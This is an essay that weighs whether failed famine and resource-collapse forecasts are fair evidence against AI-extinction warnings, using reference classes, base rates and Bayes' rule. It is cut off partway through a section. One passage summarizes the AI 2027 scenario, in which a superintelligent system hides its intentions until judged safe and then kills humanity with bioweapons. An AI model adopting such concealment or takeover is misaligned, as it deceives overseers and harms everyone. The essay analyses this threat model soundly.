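# Do resource-collapse forecasts and AI-risk claims belong in the same reference class?

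## The two kinds of claim and what a reference class is

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, some scientists warned that a growing population would soon run short of food and raw materials. The mass famines that the most famous of them expected did not happen. Today many AI researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who doubt them often cite the earlier warnings, arguing that experts were wrong about catastrophe then, so there is no reason to believe them now.

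Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) states the argument most plainly. The editorial board listed a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, alongside one from Greta Thunberg about fossil fuels and one from 1970 about mass starvation. The board wrote that it had heard too many failed predictions to be concerned about the latest.

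This argument has some merit. Nobody can test a claim about the end of humanity by waiting for it, and the record of earlier warnings is some of the little evidence available. But the argument works only if the AI warning shares whatever made the famine warnings wrong. The failed famine warnings are no reason to doubt a cancer diagnosis, for example. So the comparison depends on what each group claimed, and each group made more than one claim.

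### What the resource forecasters claimed

A *resource-collapse forecast* predicts that population or consumption will outrun food, minerals, energy or the planet's capacity to absorb pollution, causing mass death or economic collapse. The best-known came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford butterfly specialist, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He thought growing more food would save some lives, but that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. In a later edition, he extended the deadline to include the 1980s. Decades later, he complained to a reporter, in Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, that people kept quoting as predictions what he had meant as "scenarios". He had told his readers that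 the scenarios were only possibilities, but that defence doesn't apply to the book's opening sentences, in which the famines come whatever anyone does. It also doesn't apply to what he told CBS News in 1970, which Smithsonian magazine also quotes: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." He was talking about the Earth becoming unable to keep people alive.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more careful. It presented runs of a computer model, World3, which linked population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution through a hundred or so causal relationships and traced them from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in how people live, industry exhausts its resources and collapses, and then population falls. The team concluded that if growth trends continued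 unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, most probably with a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. They put no date on the decline and held that people could still choose a stable course. They called their output "prediction" only in a very limited sense, as when someone predicts that a ball thrown upward will come down without knowing where. A few pages later, however, they wrote that with no major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, a blog post, summarizes the book as a conditional claim about collapse by 2100, and quotes the researcher Graham Turner's complaint that critics keep misreporting it as a forecast of collapse before 2000. Ehrlich's deadlines have passed, but the deadline in *The Limits to Growth* has not, so it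 is too early to count that book as a failed forecast.

### What the AI warnings claim

An *AI-risk claim* is a claim that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. The term covers two different stories. In a *takeover claim*, AI systems pursue their own goals against human control. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens its criticism of such stories with a passage from AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a superintelligent system waits until people believe they have made it safe, covers the land with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 releases a dozen biological weapons because the remaining humans are in its way. In *gradual disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, people lose influence step by step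 as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture, without any takeover. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines fill those roles, governments no longer have that need, and citizens lose most of their leverage. Gradual disempowerment is harder for outsiders to check against a date than a takeover, because it might be far along before people agreed that it had begun.

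The claims also differ in how sure people are of them, which popular versions of the argument tend to omit. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, contrasts a poster by the protest group Stop AI, "AI WILL KILL US ALL", with a post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" to AI disrupting normal life within a year, a figure that included wars and other collateral damage as well as death or enslavement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems' goals match what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Pinker notes that Scott Alexander, a coauthor of AI 2027, has given figures between one in five and one in three,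 without attaching a date. If the chance is about 10%, by far the most likely outcome is still that humanity survives to 2036. A decade without extinction would be 90% likely on that view and certain on the view of a sceptic who gave extinction no chance, so it would favour the sceptic by a ratio of only 10 to 9. Against someone who had been 99% sure of doom, which is closer to the certainty of the Stop AI poster and Ehrlich's opening page, the same decade would favour the sceptic by 100 to 1.

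### Reference classes and the trouble with choosing one

Suppose a homeowner wants to know whether the builders will finish her new kitchen on time. She could study the plans, or she could ask about other kitchens in town and learn that 60 of the last 100 were finished late. Those 100 kitchens are her *reference class*, a set of past cases she treats as similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can help her estimate the chance of a delay. The 60% is the *base rate*, the share of cases in the class in which the outcome occurred. It is a sensible starting estimate even if the builder promises to finish on time.

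*Pooling* famine forecasts and AI warnings means counting them as one class. *Partial pooling* uses one group as evidence about the other, but gives it less weight than full pooling would. A *disanalogy* is a difference between two cases that affects whether the outcome of one is evidence about the other.

Now suppose her builder finished eight of his last ten kitchens on time, but her house is old, and 80% of kitchens in old houses ran late. Her chance of a late kitchen could be put at 60%, 20% or 80%, depending on which class is used. The English logician John Venn recognized this problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any single thing has endlessly many properties, so it belongs to endlessly many classes, and the frequencies in those classes differ. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

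A critic of AI warnings has a lot of freedom in choosing a reference class. Issues & Insights chose forecasts about famine, oil and climate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compared the same 10% figure with failed forecasts of war. His examples include a British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilization and Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 saw the world moving toward nuclear war. Someone defending the warnings could instead choose technologies whose makers wrongly declared them safe, or species that met a more capable competitor, and would get very different counts.

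Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The homeowner should look at this builder's work in old houses, if there is enough of it. If he has done only two such kitchens, she needs a wider class, but the rule doesn't determine which one, because "this builder's kitchens" and "kitchens in old houses" overlap without either containing the other. The problem is worse for AI warnings. Their narrowest class, warnings about machines more capable than people, contains no case whose outcome is known. Anyone applying Reichenbach's rule therefore has to use a wider class, which is how famine forecasts enter the argument.

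The American philosopher Wesley Salmon came at it from the other end. Use the broadest class that no relevant factor divides further, he advised, where a factor is relevant if splitting the class by it changes the frequency of the outcome. Salmon called such a class homogeneous. In symbols, a class A is homogeneous for an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) = P(B | A)

for every factor C that one could use to sort the cases without peeking at how they turned out. If kitchens with blue tiles run late as often as the rest, the homeowner should keep them all in, since throwing cases away costs her data and gains her nothing. If old houses run late more often, she should split. By this rule famine forecasts and AI warnings share a class only if nothing that separates them changes how often such warnings come true. Every proposed disanalogy is a candidate for C. The cases are far too few for anyone to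 measure the effect of each candidate, so people have to argue about it from how the dangers work, and most of the dispute over the comparison is an argument of that kind.

The reference class problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency, though many philosophers used to think otherwise. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argued that the main rival accounts of probability either face their own versions of the problem or avoid it but have another drawback. Suppose a researcher says that his 10% is just a personal degree of belief. If something such as past frequencies constrains the number, he must say which frequencies, and if nothing does, it is hard to see why anyone should act on it. More data would not solve this either. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, finds that statistical tools can efficiently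 reduce the problem for people who predict many cases at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case such as the future of humanity.

### Two jobs for one class

People use reference classes to measure two different things, and those who make the famine argument tend to shift from one to the other. The first is *event frequency*, which is how often a kind of event happens, such as a kitchen catching fire or a growing society outgrowing its food supply. The second is *track record*, which is how reliable a kind of argument or forecaster is. If a smoke alarm has gone off forty times for burnt toast, its next alarm is poor evidence of a fire, but the false alarms don't make the kitchen any less likely to catch fire.

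Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, keeps the two apart. For a warning about some danger it reads:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × P(warning | danger real) / P(warning | danger not real)

Event frequency goes into the odds before the warning, and the track record of the people giving warnings goes into the fraction. If they sound the alarm equally often whether or not there is danger, the fraction is 1 and the warning leaves the odds unchanged. A critic who shows that doomsayers are unreliable has therefore removed a reason for worry, but still needs some other reason to think the danger is small.

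The formula also limits what a critic can conclude from false alarms. Suppose a danger is real in 1 case out of 100, and an alarm always sounds when the danger is real and sounds 10% of the time when it is not. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Yet each alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 9%, which is a high chance of catastrophe. When the danger is rare, even a fairly good alarm produces many false alarms, so a long list of them proves less than Issues & Insights supposes. We would need to know how often the same people, reasoning in the same way, stay quiet when there is nothing to fear, and nobody records that.

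The two uses of a reference class also require different kinds of similarity. To estimate how often an event happens, we need cases where the dangers themselves are similar, so the absence of famine is evidence about AI only if whatever averted the famines, or something similar, would also apply to AI. A track record requires similar reasoning, even if the dangers are very different. A person can therefore consistently accept one comparison and reject the other.

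Most popular versions of the argument are about track records. Ben Recht (2026) makes this explicit in *The Doom Franchise*, where he groups Ehrlich, World3 and the AI forecasters by their method. He says they extend an exponential curve until everybody dies, and use charts and simulations to make the result look objective. His argument doesn't depend on whether AI resembles a resource shortage. But Recht also says climate activists use this method, and that he has more sympathy for them. If climate models deserve more trust than World3 did, then something other than the method divides the class, and Recht has to answer Salmon's question too.

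## The case for treating them as one class

Critics who group famine forecasts with AI warnings usually think the people making them talk and argue alike. Some add that societies did terrible things the last time they believed such people.

The simplest version of the case lists resource collapse and AI risk together with other scares. Pinker, in a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, put overpopulation and resource shortages in the same series of terrors as an AI that turns people into raw materials. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a longer list in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He writes that The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and that an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion.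 He also lists peak oil and several other scares, and concludes that AI is the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He doesn't examine any argument for AI risk, because he thinks the only open question is why people make such claims.

A list like this depends heavily on what its author chooses to include. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the death toll of the next pandemic would quickly reach tens of millions. Covid-19 arrived within a year or so but, by Lewis's figure, killed 7 million over three years, so the pundit was right that a pandemic was coming but overestimated its death toll. Lewis also exempts global nuclear war, which he considers a real threat to the existence of whole societies. That seems sensible, but he based the exemption on warheads and missile flight times. If technical facts can justify excluding one danger from the class, they might justify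 excluding AI too, and nobody can tell without examining them.

### Missing deadlines

Pessimists Archive's newsletter article *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) makes the closest comparison of two individuals, Ehrlich and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and one of the most pessimistic in the field, had just written in Time magazine that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. The article opens with Ehrlich's prediction that the end would come within 15 years and suggests that a reader could easily mistake it for Yudkowsky's. Ehrlich also wrote that most victims of the greatest cataclysm in history had already been born, and Yudkowsky once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will reach that age in about 2028, so it is too early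 to check the remark, and "a fair chance" would be hard to check even then. The author calls both men fatalists with too much reputation at stake to question their own positions.

Resource-collapse forecasts and AI-risk claims sound alike, but that is weak evidence for grouping them, because correct warnings of disaster sound the same way. The complaint about missed deadlines is more serious. It comes from Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, whom Ehrlich had advised as a student. Brand believed the population warnings so completely that he organized a public fast for 60 people. Decades later, in a Retro Report documentary, he asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people decide that their reason for expecting it to end was wrong.

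Ehrlich gave no number. He told the same filmmakers that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person. His earlier forecasts were much more specific about dates. According to the Pulitzer Center's *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015), he predicted that 65 million Americans would starve in the 1970s and that England would quite possibly not exist in 2000. That article dates his "next 15 years" remark to 1970, while the Retro Report transcript dates the clip to January 1979. The deadline was therefore 1985 or 1994, and the prediction failed either way. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point*, he still maintained in 2023 that he had made some mistakes "but no basic ones".

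Pessimists Archive expects that Yudkowsky, too, will never name a date after which he would admit error. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, observes in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates and rejects forecasting when superhuman AI will arrive. Mueller thinks that others have found a safer method, which is to give a probability. Morgenthau ruined his credibility by saying that nothing could prevent a third world war, whereas someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim to have been 90% right if humanity survives.

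Brand's question does have an answer if the forecaster will commit to a probability. Suppose she gives catastrophe a probability h in each decade and a sceptic gives it none. After n quiet decades, the odds have moved in the sceptic's favour by a factor of

(1 / (1 − h))^n

If h is 50%, she is 20 to 1 behind after about 43 years. If h is 10%, it takes about 284 years, so Mueller is right that nobody alive will refute the 10% forecaster by waiting. But that doesn't make her figure a trick, since one dry day can't refute a 10% chance of rain either. We can judge weather forecasters by checking hundreds of their forecasts. Extinction forecasts can't be checked that way, so the best available substitute is to score the same forecasters on smaller and nearer predictions.

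Yudkowsky's claim is even harder to test because it is about what happens once someone builds a superhuman AI, so years without one don't count against it. Critics can fairly ask what he expects to see before then, but they should also say what would change their own minds. Pessimists Archive says history will prove Yudkowsky wrong, but its article doesn't name anything that would change the author's mind.

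### Charts, simulations and plans

Recht objects to extending exponential curves until everybody dies, partly because of how the curves affect an audience. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, who uses it for quantified risk assessments and forecasts. Putting numbers on uncertainty makes it seem controllable. Once experts have made a decision look technical, the people who will live with it lose their say. Recht also draws on Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that more research won't settle such disputes, since scientists who want to disagree can always find something further to study.

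Landau-Taylor's example from AI is a long 2020 analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when "transformative AI" would arrive. She says she assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" to it because that path was simpler to analyze. He thinks most readers of such a calculation are too dazzled to ask what connects its numbers to the end of the world.

Some of them surely are. But Cotra stated the assumption herself, and a chart that persuades too easily can still be roughly right. This criticism supports giving the chart less weight. Under Bayes' rule, a warning with little weight barely changes the prior odds, and Recht's most interesting claim is about those odds.

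He says that scenarios such as AI 2027 are "design documents, not forecasts". Their writers gathered them from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors, so the scenarios describe what companies with trillions of dollars to spend are trying to make. The writers deserve little credit when the early steps of a scenario come true, because anyone who knew the companies' plans could have predicted those steps.

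This is a good criticism of the forecasters, but it is an odd reason to feel reassured. In 1968 nobody was trying to cause a famine. Parents had children for reasons of their own, while plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug were working to grow more food. If Recht is right, some of the richest companies in the world are trying to build the machines in the scenario, which makes those machines more likely to exist than something everybody is trying to prevent. His claim gives the forecasters less credit for their warning, but it also implies that the danger is more likely. Recht himself isn't reassured, and he ends by saying that the technologists' desires are what should scare us.

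The warnings may even have strengthened those desires. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's predictions of imminent superintelligence inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to start AI companies. Ehrlich's admirers joined Zero Population Growth, which urged couples to stop at two children.

The design-document argument has limits in either direction. Companies plan to build capable machines, though they often fall behind schedule. In a takeover scenario, people die because the machines depart from what their makers intended. Recht writes that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but he cites no company that has called for killing people. A forecaster can use business plans to support a prediction of capable machines, but needs a separate argument that those machines would kill everyone.

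### From possible to soon

Landau-Taylor tries to explain why such warnings keep becoming popular. He finds no widespread fear in the early Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilization. In the second half of the nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. The fear became general only after the First World War, when people expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilization. Before AI, people also feared nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming.

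He describes a common sequence that begins when intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Within their assumptions they are usually right. Running out of coal in the 1860s, for example, would have shut down industry. Some of them then describe vividly how the collapse could happen within a decade or two. These arguments are looser, although the careful ones say they are offering only a model or an illustration. He puts *The Limits to Growth* among the careful ones, and says that the intellectual core of the AI-risk movement still qualifies its predictions in the same way. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario and drop the qualifications. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest.

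The fault, in his view, is the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". Stories of robot uprisings go back at least to the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and he finds it obvious that intelligent machines could compete with people. Modern pessimists add the claim that such machines are close. He thinks that without the illustrative fiction and simplifying assumptions, that claim is only a feeling shared by a group of well-read experts.

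This is more useful than Lewis's list because it shows where to look for the mistake, but it doesn't fit Landau-Taylor's own first case very well. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, whose forecast of the end of European civilization is also among Mueller's examples, told the British parliament that the destruction would come mainly from the air. The war came seven years later. Bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, and the nuclear bomb arrived before the war ended. Baldwin was right that the danger was near but wrong about how much of Europe would survive it. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, the war killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. A habit of getting the date wrong is only weak evidence that forecasters will get the damage wrong, and vice versa, but AI forecasters need to be right about both.

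The public's loss of interest is even weaker evidence. Landau-Taylor himself says that people lose interest because deadlines pass, and seldom because anyone has refuted the original argument. He also allows that the failure of the activists' vivid scenarios may have little logical bearing on the more rigorous case behind them. He adds that technology's power to destroy grows over time, so each prediction is worth judging on its technical merits. He asks for a complete argument that justifies every step. Issues & Insights took a similar history as grounds for ignoring the latest warning altogether, which is a much stronger conclusion and harder to defend.

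Mueller draws a different lesson from the same history. He agrees with a New York Times editorial that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, and he points out that the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. This argument is about how often such dangers lead to disaster, so it could apply to AI even if the people warning about AI were excellent forecasters. But it is in tension with his impatience with alarm, because people decided to restrain nuclear weapons after decades of fearing them. If restraint prevented war, the fear may have helped prevent it too.

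### What believing the warning cost

Fear of overpopulation did great harm even without the predicted famines. Demsas (2026) reports in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that India's government carried out more than 8 million sterilizations in 1976 and 1977 and sometimes denied ration cards to people who refused. Ehrlich had wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments for such a campaign.

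In China, the connection was a computer model. Greenhalgh (2003) traced the core ideas of the one-child policy to the Club of Rome, the international group that sponsored *The Limits to Growth*. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, freely modified the Club's work and persuaded China's leaders that one child per couple was the only way out. Song had picked up *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* in Helsinki, according to Law & Liberty, and took assumptions from such alarmist Western books. The model's "optimal solution" was to cut fertility to one child per woman immediately. Song apparently didn't know that many Western scientists disputed the Club's findings. His case is a strong example of Recht's worry about numbers and authority.

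Still, the alarm was only one cause of the coercion, and in China it wasn't the first. *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy (2015)* describes how the government set targets for slower population growth in 1971, a year before *The Limits to Growth* appeared. Local officials soon kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorized pregnancies to have abortions. As much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 happened before the one-child policy began in 1980. The Western books helped Song argue for a stricter rule, but the system for enforcing it already existed.

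India's government, too, had begun to embrace population control before Ehrlich's book arrived. The development economist Gita Sen told Retro Report that the book appealed to Indian elites because it blamed poverty on large families instead of on an unequal economy. According to The New York Review of Books, American officials never made coercion their stated policy, but in their zeal they often overlooked how local officials were interpreting their directives. So the alarm could lead to harm that no senior official had ordered, because it gave people with power over the poor an urgent reason to use that power.

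Critics of AI warnings fear that this will happen again. When prominent technologists signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month halt to training powerful AI systems, Pessimists Archive replied that delay would kill people whom drugs discovered with AI could have saved. Yudkowsky wanted governments to go further, tracking every sale of the specialized chips that AI needs and destroying rogue data centers by airstrike. A 2026 book review in Reason objects to authors who would risk nuclear war to carry out such strikes and who maintain that their measures would barely affect most people's daily lives. Lewis has the more ordinary worry that rules for AI will hold back economies and hurt the poor more than elites.

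None of this shows that a warning is false. It matters for deciding what to do about one. Suppose a policy has a certain cost C and would remove a fraction r of the risk of some harm H, which otherwise has probability p. The policy is worth adopting only if

p × r × H > C

Critics mostly use the famine comparison to dispute p. The population programs give separate reasons to doubt what alarmed people say about r and C. India's food came from better crops, to which the sterilizations contributed nothing, and the people harmed by the campaign were mostly not the people whom the forecasts had frightened. Someone who takes AI risk seriously could accept all of that and become more suspicious of drastic remedies. But if H is the death of everyone, even a small p and a modest r can justify a large C. A critic who argues only from C therefore has to show that a given policy wouldn't work or would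 itself add to the danger.

### The argument in steps

The best version of the case for pooling leaves out the insults and goes roughly like this:

1. The resource-collapse forecasts that set dates for mass famine failed.
2. AI-risk claims share important features with those forecasts. Their makers extend a growth curve, fill the gaps with a scenario or a model, and move from "this could happen" to "this will happen soon".
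3. Those shared features caused the earlier forecasts to fail. *This premise carries the weight.*
4. What caused the errors then will probably cause similar errors now.
5. So the earlier failures are a reason to give AI-risk claims less credence.

Without the third premise, the argument rests only on a resemblance. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) argues, about Ehrlich alone, that his old mistake didn't prove his later warnings wrong but did justify scepticism, because he might still be relying on the same false premises. To extend that scepticism to people who have never worked on population, a critic has to identify a premise or habit they share with him and show that it caused his mistake.

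Several of the popular candidates fail this test. Ehrlich's refusal to admit error came after his forecast failed, so it can't have caused the failure. Frightening language didn't cause the larger harvests that proved the forecast wrong. His overconfidence is a better candidate, because he told Retro Report that he had "expressed more certainty" to get people to act. If AI researchers inflate their numbers for the same reason, their warnings deserve less weight. Exaggerating to spur action wouldn't explain why there was enough food, though it would explain why a forecaster sounded too sure.

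Sen's explanation was that people tend to apply to human beings the sort of models that suit insects, when human beings "do all kinds of things to change our destiny". Butterflies that run short of food can't breed better plants or decide to have fewer offspring, but Indian farmers adopted new crop varieties and couples in much of the world chose smaller families. On this account, Ehrlich's forecasts failed because he left out, or badly underestimated, what people would do in response. A critic who wants to use his failure against the AI forecasters has to name the response they have left out and give some reason to think it would work on AI.

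## The case for keeping them apart

People who would keep the two kinds of claim apart usually start by asking why anyone finds a false alarm informative. Scott Alexander, a coauthor of AI 2027, took up this question in a 2024 essay after someone online cited the old fear of coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. He had met the argument many times, usually with overpopulation or global cooling as the example. He always replied that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asked how we know AI isn't more like those. The reply seemed to surprise people every time, so he wondered whether he had misunderstood them and looked for a version of the argument that worked.

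### What one example can prove

Perhaps the coffee story shows that an alarm can be false, but hardly anybody denies that.

The comparison may be meant to remind readers of other panics they have lived through, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander preferred this reading. But the same readers can also recall tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, which people worried about too little. To draw a rule of thumb from the panics, a critic would have to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers. Alexander thought nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

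The story may also be one small piece of evidence among many. For example, someone who expects Russia to defeat Ukraine might mention that Russia has good tanks. But war has many aspects, and each side is bound to lead in some of them. If the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, we learn almost nothing about who will win from hearing that he found one.

A little arithmetic shows how much the search matters. Suppose there have been 100 warnings, each with a chance f of being false. A critic who can look through all of them will find at least one false alarm with probability

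1 − (1 − f)^100

If f, the share of warnings that are false, is only 10%, the critic has a 99.997% chance of finding at least one false alarm. If f is 90%, the chance is almost exactly 100%. Finding a false alarm is therefore almost no evidence about which value of f is right. If the critic had picked a single warning at random and it had turned out to be false, that would have favoured 90% over 10% by nine to one. But Ehrlich's prediction of famines is far from a random pick, because it is one of the most famous failed forecasts of the last century.

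Alexander also considered a broader version of the argument, that all past predictions of the world's end have failed. He answered that overpopulation forecasters predicted many deaths, not everyone's, and that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true. His examples were the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. He is mostly right about the forecasters, although Ehrlich's remark to CBS about "the end" went further than his book. The examples are weaker because they are disasters, and he needs people who predicted them. Baldwin is an adequate example for the war, but Alexander names nobody who predicted the Black Death.

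A perfect record of survival is the only record anyone could have on extinction, because a correct forecast would leave nobody to record it. Famines and wars leave survivors, so we can at least score forecasts of them whether they prove right or wrong.

Alexander then questioned an anecdote from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. Alexander had enjoyed this as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it has the same form as the coffee story. An expert once wrongly called something impossible, but experts have also rightly called things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. Alexander admitted that he hadn't objected to the anecdote when it supported his view, and he never found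 an interpretation that fully justified either story.

### Counting warnings

Single examples prove little, so we need many, and someone has to choose them. An essay posted online in 2025 argued that people who warned against earlier innovations were often right by their own standards. It noted that we no longer recite poetry as people once did, sing together for entertainment or let children roam alone. One reader replied with a list of failed predictions, including the Rapture, and pointed out that picking examples is a poor way to settle the matter in either direction. Sceptics claim that people lean towards apocalyptic thinking and overrate the threat from anything new, but only an unbiased sample of past warnings could test that. Another reader noticed that the essay's examples were all about moral decline, which has little to do with whether a technology will kill people.

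Researchers have tried to assemble larger samples, and their results differ widely. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Kesten Green (2011) described how he and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong searched the literature and asked experts for situations that resembled the alarm over global warming. They collected 71 and kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast that people's effect on the physical environment would cause a human catastrophe, and had called for strong action. By their scoring, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and governments acted in 23 of the cases and did harm in 20.

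In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner gathered 88 cases that someone had described as regulation of a nonexistent danger. In about a third the danger was real, and in another third scientists hadn't settled the question. Only four were clearly false alarms. One was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others involved saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease.

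One study found the alarm-raisers wrong in every case, and the other found their accusers wrong in more than nine cases out of ten. Neither study provides the unbiased sample the sceptic asked for.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked Green and Armstrong's scoring of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, because he had worked on radon himself. They had scored the forecast of lung cancer −1, which meant that radon was good for people. As Gelman understood it, radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. If real dangers can score −1, then the result of zero out of 26 reflects the scorers' judgment more than the accuracy of the warnings.

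Hansen and Tickner lean the other way, counting a warning as a false alarm only if regulators acted and later science gave high confidence that there was no such risk. The scare about vaccines and autism doesn't count, because no regulator stopped the vaccinations. Neither does a scare about coffee, which some researchers had linked to pancreatic cancer. Most people would call both false alarms. Because Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics of regulation had already picked out, their figure measures how often those critics are right, not how often warnings are right.

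The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen hazards where warnings came true but people were slow to act. Reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896, and a credible warning about asbestos from 1898. The most relevant case is CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Scientists warned about them in 1974, midway through the decade for which Ehrlich had predicted famines. The warning was global and called for an industry to change its ways. Anyone who ignored it because it sounded like Ehrlich would have been wrong to do so. It also seems to meet all of Green's conditions, yet he counted no accurate forecast, so he must either have left it out or scored it as wrong. But the agency chose its cases because people had neglected them, so the collection can't show how many other warnings turned out to be false.

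It isn't clear how to score a warning that people heed. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little broke. The warning may have been a false alarm, or the repairs may have prevented the failures. Some countries that did much less also had few problems, which suggests the warning was exaggerated, but those countries often had fewer old computers and used software that others had fixed. An honest list of past warnings would include many cases that are just as hard to classify.

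### Reference class tennis

Without an agreed list of reference classes, each side can pick the one that suits it. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this *reference class tennis*. A writer on the web forum Less Wrong had put the arrival of superintelligence in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and given that class a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson put the same event in a class of sudden jumps in growth, along with the first animal brains, the first humans, farming and industry. He calculated from the earlier jumps that the next economy might double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the beginning of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anybody who expects things to carry on roughly as before will look foolish. The argument can continue indefinitely because AI does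 have something in common with every one of these classes.

People can also easily choose a reference class for AI catastrophe that suits their view. A sceptic can cite failed predictions of doom, for which Green's list gives a success rate of zero. Opponents can cite new technologies that did great harm, or the large animals that died out after humans, a more capable competitor, reached their continents.

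Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, put numbers on several such classes, as a starting point for estimating the chance of human extinction within fifty years. When a much more capable species appeared, an average of about 6.7% of the other species died out. That average covers measures running from zero to 67%, and a different way of averaging them gives about 0.5%. For threatening inventions he got about 3.9%. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so this figure owes a lot to the assumption he started from, which after n harmless inventions gives the next one a chance of

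0.5 / (n + 1)

Someone who thinks 10 past inventions looked threatening gets 4.5%, and someone who counts 100 gets 0.5%. A third class, of known threats such as asteroids and supernovas, gives about 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the figure for species.

Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection "not all that damning". He says some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. His own high numbers depend heavily on what humans did to other animals. In an interview reproduced in *Reference class forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended trying several classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they don't, "you need to do some more thinking", which surely applies to the thousandfold disagreement here.

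Keeping the classes apart doesn't necessarily help the people who are worried about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are critics of the warnings, agree in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. They argue that a past case is informative to the degree that the process behind it resembles the process behind the new one. In their view, animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths all fail that test. They also think that without past cases or a tested theory, an estimate of 10% is only a guess. Someone who rejects the famine comparison on these grounds can't then use animal extinctions as evidence of AI risk.

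### Asking what prevented the famines

Yudkowsky mostly prefers not to argue over which reference class is right, and asks instead why past cases are ever a good guide. Suppose a student always expects to finish her assignments ten days early and always finishes one day early. We can confidently predict that she will finish the next one a day early, even if she says this time is different, because the same student with the same habits is producing each result. If she is now one of twelve people on a group project, a different process is producing the result, and her record is a weaker guide.

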